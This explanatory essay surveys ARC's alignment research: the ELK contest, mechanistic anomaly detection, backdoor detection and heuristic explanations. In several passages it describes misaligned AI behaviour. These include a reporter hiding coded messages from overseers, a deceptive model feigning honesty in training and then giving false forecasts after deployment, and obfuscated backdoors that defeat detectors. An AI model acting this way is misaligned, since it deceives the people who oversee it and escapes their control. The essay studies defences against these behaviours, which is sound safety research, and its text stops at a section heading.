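In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the public between $5,000 and $50,000 for a method that could handle every counterexample ARC had published. It listed nine features of its hardest case, including an arbitrarily large predictor with a short description, and tampering that no later test could reveal. A proposal had to work with all nine at once, or explain why some were impossible. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mainly to find researchers whom ARC might hire. The winners in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* include Jacob Hilton, who later ran ARC.

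The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC had reserved $50,000 for a promising proposal that was new to it or that took a new idea to refute, but no one received that prize. Several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that ARC had not seen before, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC had not expected the entries to resemble each other so much. The overlap suggests that ARC had already covered the obvious ideas fairly well, although all the entrants had read the same report, which probably led many of them in the same direction.

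The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI. If the reporter gives true answers, a second model should be able to use them, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. The human simulator's answers should help less, because they contain no information about hidden events. But the reporter could communicate with the second model in code, varying its wording to pass on information unrelated to what the answers mean.

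Some entrants proposed allowing only short, standard answers and checking them for consistency. But the reporter could still hide a message in details that nobody can check, for instance by inventing events on the far side of the moon that encode it. People can avoid questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, many relevant facts are equally uncheckable, including whether any tampering has occurred. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to entries that only this harder counterexample could defeat.

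Sam Marks proposed that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in the reporter's answers. A thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until he does it between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the last two attempts, but the simulator reports that the diamond is missing in every attempt until the last, when it reports that the diamond is safe.

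Penalising that jump requires measuring how much the world has changed, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the predictor's internal state very little but may completely change the world it describes, so an honest reporter would have to jump as well.

Three other winning proposals, one by Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, would train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. The first predictor is simple, so honesty should be the easiest policy to learn, and each new reporter needs only a small update. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. They expect a system that becomes honest early in training to stay honest, because that takes smaller changes than becoming dishonest.

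The counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a completely different model, such as one tracking objects instead of cells in the Game of Life. At first it may use the new model for only a small part of each forecast, so its forecasts change gradually. But the honest reporter immediately needs a complete second translation, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler than adding that translation. The result could be a reporter that is honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and answers as a human would about the rest.

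### Only questions with clear answers

All these proposals and counterexamples concern a restricted version of the problem. ARC asked for truthful answers only when a person already understands the question and the right answer would be obvious to anyone who knew what had happened. The model does not have to explain new physics or settle borderline cases.

Suppose someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one. A model that says the chair looks the same because nobody has touched it is clearly wrong, but the report does not require the model to decide what makes a chair "the same" chair. Now suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence his choice when someone asks him for a random number, and he picks seven. The model may call this chance, because people have no better explanation for such choices. But if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the model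 must not claim that he said it because he learned it at school.

Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that even this limited honesty would be enough to use powerful AI safely. People need to know whether they are alive, healthy and free to think, and these questions have clear answers as long as things are going well. They could leave harder questions, such as what kind of distant future to aim for, to wiser future versions of themselves. Each day they would use the AI's answers to judge which of their possible future selves they trust most, and that self would make the next choice.

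They acknowledged a gap in this plan. An advertisement might subtly change someone's values so that five years later the person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. No single day would look wrong, and a truthful answer to a simple question would not reveal the manipulation. Their best guess at a solution was to compare many possible futures in which the person had seen a different advertisement. If the person cares about paperclips in only one of these futures, the AI should not trust that conclusion. This requires the AI to reason reliably about events that never took place. The restriction makes ELK easier to state and study but leaves some of the difficulty for other methods to solve.

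### How ARC answered its critics

ARC found it plausible that the simplest method would work, because training might never produce a human simulator. People rarely answer a question by working out what the questioner would believe, and the predictor has already built an understanding of the situation that the reporter could put into words. But ARC said nobody had an argument that the method would work.

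The human simulator may also be more plausible than it sounds, since the reporter could reuse the predictor's existing ability to forecast what people will say. Christiano and colleagues did not rely on this, because they expected a simulator to sometimes be easier to learn than the translator even if it had to model people from scratch. Their argument shows that training could go wrong in this way. Showing that it usually does would require experiments on trained models, and the report contains none.

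Others hoped to avoid the problem by using only weaker AI systems, whose work people can check with methods such as debate. Those systems might solve alignment before anyone needs to trust a stronger one. ARC considered this a reasonable hope but did not want to depend on it, because competition might lead someone to use stronger systems first.

Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. He and his colleagues argued that the work would be useful even if it failed, because developers can learn from each counterexample what to look out for, and the rejected methods might work well enough in less extreme cases. If they had suddenly had to make a powerful AI safe, they would have trained many reporters with different penalties and data, and rejected any plan for which even one reported tampering.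 This is sensible, since only one reporter has to be honest, but they expected it to fail for large models that learn to pursue goals of their own.

### Why ELK came first

ARC chose this problem because it believed that much of the difficulty of alignment lay in it. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of an AI trained to bake delicious cakes. Once it is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. To avoid this, the researchers would use imitative generalisation and amplification to give people the knowledge the AI would have acquired, so that people could judge each plan by its real consequences. The researchers would then train a new AI on those judgements. This approach fails if the knowledge comes in a form people cannot interpret, an obstacle that solving ELK would remove. The researchers also looked for hard cases in the other steps and concluded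 that ELK contained much of the difficulty of the whole approach.

They hoped the same techniques would help with deceptive alignment, where good ratings also fail to distinguish an honest model from a dishonest one. But solving ELK would not by itself prevent deceptive alignment.

Starting with ELK is easier to defend than the view that it holds most of the difficulty. The problem is concrete, and researchers can work on it without first settling what people value or what an agent is. But the estimate of its importance came from a quick search for problems in a plan that was still rough. The report also gives reason for caution, because nearly all its proposals deal with translating between two models of the world, and Christiano and colleagues could not say whether that was 50 per cent or 5 per cent of what remained of ELK. The rest included predictors that learn to search for ways to reach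 a goal, for which they had only preliminary ideas.

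## Detecting when a good result has the wrong cause

During 2022, ARC's researchers moved almost entirely to examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, an idea from their 2021 report. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano described work with Mark Xu that no longer needed a reporter to translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms. When the predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear on camera, their approach, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), would check only whether it makes that forecast for the same reason as in cases that people trust.

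### The vault, step by step

The owner first collects situations in which she is confident that nobody tampered with anything. In these situations, the predictor usually forecasts a video of an undisturbed diamond. That pattern is specific, because millions of pixels have to form a diamond, cameras at different angles have to agree, and it has to look the same over time.

The next step is to explain this pattern. Christiano wanted an explanation that starts from the network's parameters and inputs and shows how the computation produces the pattern. This differs from saying that training made the predictor match reality and that real diamonds stay where they are. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so successive frames look alike. He did not expect anyone to prove this about a large network, but hoped for a heuristic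 explanation, which supports an estimate without proving it.

Finally, the owner tests whether the explanation covers a new case. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The forecast video looks the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation does not apply. If he hacks the camera instead, the video no longer depends on light from the vault. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test, because the atoms normally stay in place by withstanding small disturbances, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave them in the same arrangement.

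Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) looks for unusual processing inside the model. A model may process a strange input through its usual mechanism and a normal-looking input through a different one.

### Which reasons to trust

A real network may have thousands of reasons for predicting a diamond, and the owner does not know which are bad. Under Christiano's proposed rule, she supplies only one number, ε, which must be larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad cause. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the pattern might be the complete set of good ones. A new case passes only if every such set accounts for it.

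Suppose ε is 0.1 per cent and the diamond appears on camera for four reasons.

| Why the diamond appears | Share of trusted cases | Share left without this reason | New case with this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 5% | Passes |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.94% | 95.06% | Passes |
| An unusual lock stops the thief | 0.05% | 99.95% | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 99.99% | Flagged |

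The rule flags both the tampering and the lock, which is harmless but rare. Christiano considered such false alarms manageable, because the owner could make ε smaller or ask the AI for plans that work for more typical reasons. The rule also depends on leaving out whole mechanisms. If people could leave out individual cases, they could leave out any new one, and the rule would flag everything.

A more serious problem arises when the AI does something good in a new way. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a robber is as unfamiliar as a hacked camera. An early commenter on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* thought the typical important case would be like this.

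Christiano's tentative remedy was to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A safe diamond produces both the normal picture and the normal weight, whether nobody tried to steal it or a defence succeeded. A robber has to fake the two readings separately. The owner could therefore accept new defences as long as the readings agree because the diamond is safe, and flag cases where they agree for another reason. Christiano mostly set this idea aside until he knew more about how explanations would work.

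### A model that waits for its chance

Christiano hoped that the same test would help with deceptive alignment. He imagined a network that forecasts videos but has the goal of maximising the number of paperclips. During training, it concludes that it has to forecast accurately to survive. After deployment, it gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion.

The network uses the same parts to produce honest forecasts in training and false ones in deployment. In training, the forecasts vary because the network's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In deployment, they vary with its strategy. If the explanation of the training behaviour captures this difference, the first false forecast is an anomaly, even if nobody can see what is wrong with it. Developers could then shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano conceded that this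 would not be enough if a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could work out the right answer to the flagged case.

### Three challenges and a forecast

In December 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano divided the plan into three challenges: defining precisely what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case happened because of a given explanation. He thought all three were very difficult, but he had some intuition for why the definition and the check should be possible, and he expected significant progress over the next six months. He had no simple argument that explanations could be found efficiently, and he considered this the main technical risk.

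He thought it was worth trying anyway because explaining a behaviour of GPT-3 might take no more parameters than the model has. If so, a computer might build the explanation alongside the model during training, using a similar amount of computing. The explanation would be too long for a person to read, but nobody would need to read it. The Game of Life is a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. Its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation of a regularity in the game may involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. However, a pattern can cause a regularity only if it appears often enough, so a search that uses as much computing as the simulation should also find it. Christiano found this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample, but he did not claim to have shown it in general.

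He also worried that, even with correct labels for every situation, training might not find any efficient way to tell a safe diamond from a faked one. There would then be no knowledge to elicit, because in an important sense the predictor would not know it was forecasting a fake.

Prime numbers provide a simple analogy. Fermat's test raises a number *a* to the power *n* and checks whether the result leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime *n* passes, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, so a number can pass for two different reasons. Christiano wanted to know whether a test like this could be mechanically turned into one that distinguishes the two reasons. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, he gave reasons to think that some mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart efficiently, and four ways people might still be able to detect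 tampering.

A sceptic could say that the plan only moves the hard part of alignment into the search for explanations. Christiano answered that once ARC had defined what counts as an explanation, finding one would be a well-posed search problem, whereas much of alignment has not even been clearly stated. That would be progress even if the search turned out to be intractable, but ARC would need the definition first.

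The six-month forecast looks too optimistic. In July 2023, when Filan interviewed Xu, the two still described a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly as a hope. "Significant progress" is vague, and ARC may well have made some. But the check that Christiano had expected to be tractable still did not exist three years later.

Other researchers tried to build detectors without waiting for a theory. According to *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a team at EleutherAI tested methods that estimate how much each internal part of a language model affects its output. None consistently beat simpler detectors that use only the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors worked well on some tasks, but that none was effective across all models and tasks. These detectors look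 for statistical outliers and do not use explanations in ARC's sense, so the results are only weak evidence against ARC's plan, though they suggest that easier substitutes for it are unreliable.

### The backdoor game

ARC obtained precise results on backdoor detection, a simpler problem that Christiano had recommended as a test in 2022. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues modeled this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

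The attacker chooses a range of inputs and an original function *f* that answers 0 or 1. A trigger is then picked at random from the inputs. The attacker writes a backdoored function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received. The defender may read the function's full description.

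The trigger must be random. If attackers could choose it, they could take any two functions that disagree on a single input, and no one could tell which was the original.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. It measures how flexible the functions are, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The symbol Θ means the formula is exact only up to a constant factor.

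The winning strategy is to train several new models on the suspect function's answers and take a majority vote. Suppose *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. In the proof, each model trains on about 200,000 random inputs, so at most about one model in five trains on an input where *f* and *f*\* differ. The others train only on answers that *f* would also give, and most of them correctly predict *f*'s answer on the trigger. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's, the defender reports a backdoor. With enough models, the strategy fails at most about 1.5 per cent of the time.

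The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so the researchers also asked what a fast defender can do. If a fast algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, the same voting strategy defends that class quickly. Some classes can also be defended quickly even though no fast algorithm can learn them, at least in an idealised setting where programs can consult a shared source of random answers.

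But for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are roughly as expressive as neural networks, fast defence is impossible under widely held cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. To make the backdoored version, the attacker removes the part of the key that determines the answer to the trigger and writes in the opposite answer. An obfuscator then scrambles the code so that no fast algorithm can distinguish two programs with the same behaviour. A fast defender who is given the whole program and the trigger can therefore do barely better than chance at detecting the backdoor.

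### Why a finished network may not be enough

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to an aligned model, the backdoored function to a deceptive one, and the trigger to a sign that training is over. Other researchers had already shown that it can be infeasible to tell whether a model contains a backdoor. The circuit result shows that even seeing the trigger may not make this feasible.

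Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this cryptographic construction. But trained networks are already very hard to understand, so ARC treats obfuscation as a potential problem in practice. In the worst case, an auditor who receives only the finished network may be unable to rule out deception, however carefully they study it.

Developers have one advantage over this auditor, because they can watch the network form. In the circuit construction, a defender with the attacker's original key could easily recognise the trigger, and a record of training might play a similar role. By June 2026, keeping such a record had become part of ARC's main plan, though nobody has yet shown that it works. ARC researcher Mike Winer wrote that the organisation wants to note each new structure as training adds it to the network, and believes that no detector will withstand an adversary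 without this.

The successful voting defence is less useful for alignment than it looks. It works because the trigger is random, so the new models probably never see it. A deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it is still in training. New models trained in much the same way might also become deceptive for the same reasons.

Christiano and colleagues were therefore more interested in a defence for decision trees. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. With random inputs, each question halves the share of inputs that continue along a given path, so a change that affects very few inputs normally takes effect only after many questions. The defender counts the questions and flags the input if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of meeting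 30 or more questions.

This defence runs the suspect function only once and looks at how it reached its answer, which is what MAD is supposed to do for neural networks. Extending it is difficult. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that affects a single input, yet every step inside the formula receives each combination of its own inputs at least an eighth of the time, so looking for rare events at individual steps doesn't reveal the backdoor. Someone would first have to rewrite the formula in a form that exposes it.

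### Objections from a former colleague

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, became sceptical of the plan and published his reasons in 2025. He said he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking, so some of his objections may have answers he did not know.

He doubted that MAD could separate tampering from harmless surprises. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm to defend the diamond. If the trusted cases contain no such robots, it is hard to see why MAD should count this defence as the usual reason but not a hacked camera. By his account, his colleagues agreed that extreme cases like this would cause false alarms, but expected false alarms to be rarer than he did. He feared that even a different type of drill might set off the alarm. There was no algorithm to test, so neither side could show it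 was right.

ARC's proposed solution relied on the fact that half-finished tampering looks inconsistent. If someone deletes half of the AI's actions from an honest defence, the diamond may disappear, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If they delete half of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi thought this was clever but found several problems:

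- The AI might hire people to do the tampering. Without the hiring, no tampering takes place, so deleting actions may never produce an inconsistent picture.
- The robber might tamper with the cameras while the AI honestly defends them. Deleting half of the defence leaves half of the cameras unprotected, so the honest plan looks like tampering.
- ARC had no concrete way to make these deletions using explanations, and he did not see why explanations would be especially suited to it.

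According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted the problem of the tampering robber as a weakness and had no solution.

ARC had also studied an easier problem, in which people have a slow model they trust and want to know when a fast model would disagree with it. An anomaly is then any case where the two would disagree, but it is hard to detect one without running the slow model. Matolcsi gave the example of a chess network and an exhaustive search through all possible games. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's internal steps to parts of the search, as ARC's rough plan seemed to require.

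His objection about deceptive alignment is perhaps the most basic. A deceptive model behaves well in training and later betrays people for the same reason, to gain power. The betrayal is not an anomaly if "the usual reason" includes seeking power, and a definition narrow enough to exclude power-seeking may also flag harmless novelties as anomalies. Christiano's paperclip example assumes that an explanation can separate the decision to be honest from the aim behind it, and nobody has shown how to do that.

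In the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first post in Matolcsi's series, one defender of the plan compared the search for explanations with training. Training determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from something deeper. The defender argued that a search that works the same way should not treat "the model acts deceptively" as a basic fact, because for the model, deception follows from its goals. Matolcsi replied that training only has to produce a model that performs well. The search would have to explain scheming even when that does not help explain good performance, and he saw no reason to expect that it would.

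Another researcher at ARC agreed that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most, and said that Christiano still seemed to think all the objections could be resolved. The researcher himself thought the best argument for the work did not depend on MAD. He expected that if ARC could develop a theory of explanation that works on neural networks, it would be useful for something. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the definite route from explanations to a solution of ELK, which was much of the 2022 plan's appeal.

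### On the back burner

In June 2026, Winer listed MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan. He thought that, if it worked, it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. But he wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He could not explain how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. He added that many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but that they had mostly set MAD aside while they tried to understand why models perform well.

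Winer was speaking for himself, but his account reverses part of Christiano's 2022 judgement. Christiano expected the check for individual cases to be tractable and saw the search for explanations as the main risk. The search is still unsolved, but ARC can work on concrete versions of it, while the check has yet to be stated precisely. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organisation reoriented its research in 2025 around a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does.

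## Heuristic explanations: estimating without proof

Anomaly detection required a precise definition of an explanation, and one candidate is a mathematical proof. Proving that a network answers at least 95 per cent of questions correctly, without trying every question, requires some knowledge of how the network works. ARC funded an attempt to write such proofs. The difficulties the researchers met are ARC's main evidence for wanting something weaker than proof.

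### Why proofs are too demanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks got 99.9 per cent of them right on average. The researchers then worked out that each network gives more weight to larger numbers, for instance about 3.4 times as much to 50 as to 49, and copies the numbers to its output according to their weight.

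This knowledge let them prove a minimum accuracy with much less computation. In one proof, they checked only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. They showed that a network that gets these right must also get the more varied inputs right. In shorter proofs, they avoided checking every combination of three numbers and replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations.

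| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simplified inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through combinations of three numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use very cheap approximations for two parts of the network | About 2 million | 28.3% |

The second method takes about four million times less work than the first and proves an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. After that, the proven accuracy falls quickly. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the lower figures reflect only what the researchers could not prove.

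Much of the loss comes from small errors. Gross and colleagues could simplify one large table of numbers inside the network with little effect. But when they separately simplified the smaller tables that multiply together to make it, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made their upper bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so they could no longer prove anything useful about accuracy.

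Suppose a network adds up 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the errors are unrelated, the total will usually be within about 200 of zero. But someone writing a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000 unless they can show that the errors mostly cancel. This means proving that a pattern is absent, which is hard even in pure mathematics. For example, each digit seems to make up a tenth of the digits of π, but nobody has proved it.

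ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run. The evidence comes from a one-layer network with a toy task, and better proofs may exist. But errors can combine in many more ways in larger networks, so ARC had good reason to try other methods. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, analysed the same small network by estimating the errors instead of setting limits on them. According to ARC, his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Proofs may also be useful for grading explanations that researchers have found by other means, a use that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents.

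### The presumption of independence

Wu's estimates rest on an idea from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Instead of ruling out every hidden connection between two quantities, they assume that there is none until someone points one out. If nobody knows how X and Y are related, the best guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

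$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating this principle in almost the same form in 2012. The standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. But a random number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if whether x is prime is unrelated to whether x + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². Adding up these probabilities for all numbers below one million gives about 6,250 pairs.

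There are in fact 8,169, and the gap comes from connections that are easy to find. Every prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. However, a prime x above 3 is not divisible by 3, which raises the chance that x + 2 is divisible by 3 from a third to a half and lowers the estimate by a quarter. The corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes quickly become small. Together, all the corrections raise the estimate by about 32 per cent, to roughly 8,250, within about 1 per cent of the true number.

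Such an estimate can also be completely wrong. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until someone notices that one of the two is always even. It also predicts about three solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ with a and b up to a million. There are none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, which is much harder to notice. On the other hand, Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The presumption of independence predicts that solutions exist but are rare, and a mathematician found one in 1988.

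Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and thought they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously. Without formal rules, they had to judge their own arguments, and they could not measure how often similar arguments would support false conclusions.

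### Means, covariances and cumulants

Christiano and colleagues proposed logic circuits as a simple setting for finding such rules. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random bits. One method, mean propagation, goes through the circuit gate by gate and estimates only how often each gate outputs 1, treating the gate's inputs as independent.

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are fair coin flips, each inner gate of the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₁ AND x₃) outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so mean propagation gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the whole circuit. But the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1, so the true probability is 1/8. The estimate is too low because both inner gates depend on x₁ and therefore tend to agree.

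Covariance propagation also keeps track of how pairs vary together. The covariance of X and Y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[XY] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The variance of x₁ (its covariance with itself) is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. In each inner gate, x₁ affects the output only when the other input is 1, which happens half the time. The covariance of the two gates is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, the right answer.

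Tracking pairs of variables is not always enough. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Any two of x₁, x₂ and x₁ XOR x₂ are independent, but they determine the third, and the three can never all be 1. Cumulant propagation handles this case by also tracking groups of three or more. The cumulant of a group measures the part of its joint behaviour that smaller groups do not account for. Here it is −1/8, which cancels the 1/8 that means and covariances give as the probability that all three are 1.

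| What the method tracks | (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₁ AND x₃) | (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₁ XOR x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Means and covariances | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Means, covariances and cumulants of three | 1/8 | 0 |
| True value | 1/8 | 0 |

A circuit with 1,000 gates has about 500,000 pairs of gates and 166 million groups of three, so someone has to choose which groups to track, and that choice is part of the explanation. Christiano and colleagues designed an estimator that accepts any choice, but it often returned impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1.

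*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) applies covariance propagation to neural networks. The method approximates the numbers in each layer with a bell curve and calculates the means and covariances for the next layer. Most of the arithmetic in a layer turns one bell curve into another, but many networks also replace every negative number with zero. If the numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, half of them become exactly zero. The best-matching bell curve then has a mean of about 0.40 and puts a quarter of the numbers below zero, although none of them are negative. Such errors may cancel out or build up over many layers, and the method provides no guarantee either way.

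### Why not just run the network?

Running a circuit on random inputs is often easier and more accurate than any of this. Wu avoids sampling because it can show that a circuit usually outputs 1 but not why. A scrambled copy of the circuit would produce the same sample, even if nobody could understand how it worked.

Suppose a circuit has 20 input bits and outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Most people would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. The estimator Wu has in mind would count only the 100 known answers and still treat the other million or so as coin flips, so its estimate would rise from 0.5 to about 0.50005. It would work this way because ARC wants mechanistic estimates, which follow from a network's structure. They don't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones, an assumption that a deceptive model violates.

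### An estimator that nobody can build yet

Christiano and colleagues wanted a single program, a heuristic estimator, that could evaluate all such arguments. In Wu's notation, G(X | π) is the program's best estimate of a quantity X given the arguments π. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, which it revises when it receives a better argument.

They listed six conditions for a good estimator. It should get constants right, and its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms. It should respect proofs, so that it never gives a negative estimate for a quantity proved to be nonnegative. Its estimates should not change when irrelevant arguments are added, or when relevant ones are repeated or reordered. Finally, it should presume independence. They knew of no estimator that meets all six conditions.

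They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because that is impossible. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. Someone then proves that A is +1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who reveals only the arguments for one side can mislead the estimator in this way. ARC calls this problem cherry-picking and lists it among its open questions.

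*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity at 100 and also estimates that this is 5 too low, it should have said 105 in the first place. In symbols:

$$G\big(X - G(X \mid \pi) \,\big|\, \pi\big) = 0$$

The paper argues for two stronger versions. Iterated estimation requires the estimator's prediction of its own estimate after receiving more arguments to match its current estimate. Error orthogonality requires, roughly, that its errors on one quantity have no predictable connection with its estimates of others. Checking whether a given estimator has these properties is hard. The researchers also tried a more measurable condition, that errors should average to zero over a range of problems, but found obstacles to meeting it in both of the problems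 they studied. In 2025, Wu wrote that there was still no satisfactory list of conditions, much less an estimator that met them.

### Measuring surprise

ARC also needed a way to compare explanations, so that a computer could search for good ones. Its method, called surprise accounting, adds the number of arbitrary choices in an explanation to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly predicting a fair coin flip.

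ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so if each output were a coin flip, 256 TRUEs in a row would be 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. Specifying that this gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits.

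| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Each row includes the observations above it. The third row is hardly better than the second, but it makes the last step possible. Together, the patterns show that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so one or the other is always TRUE. Whoever built the circuit chose one half at random and made the other its opposite, so there is probably nothing more to find.

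Under this method, a list of memorised facts counts as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. But the circuit is an easy case, because its designer knew what the best explanation was. ARC describes surprise accounting as an informal framework with many details missing, and nobody can yet calculate the total for a large network.

### The first bet: everything has an explanation

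The plan to use such explanations for AI safety relies on the assumptions that every regularity in a network has an explanation and that a computer can find it with about as much compute as it took to train the network. Either assumption could fail without the other.

ARC calls the first bet the no-coincidence principle, after the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that an apparently outrageous mathematical coincidence has a reason. ARC also expects the explanation to be not much longer than the statement it explains. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who criticised its plans for anomaly detection, finds this plausible but doubtful. His most worrying possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly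 expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason for it. They are therefore committed to thinking that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the reason, which Matolcsi called awkward for the foundation of an alignment plan.

Eric Neyman of ARC turned the principle into a precise conjecture, which appears in Wu's thesis. It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and whether any input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. For a random circuit with n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a one in 1,000 chance of producing such an output, so there should be about 1,000 matches. A circuit with none would be an outrageous coincidence, unless something in its structure prevents them.

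Neyman conjectures that some fast program can recognise such structure with the help of a hint. Every circuit without matches must have a reasonably short hint that makes the program accept it, but for at least 99 per cent of random circuits, no hint may do so. The program may make mistakes on the remaining 1 per cent, so a hint can be much weaker than a proof. This computational version gives mathematicians something definite to prove or refute, but it requires only that hints exist, not that there is a way to find them.

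### The second bet: someone can afford to find it

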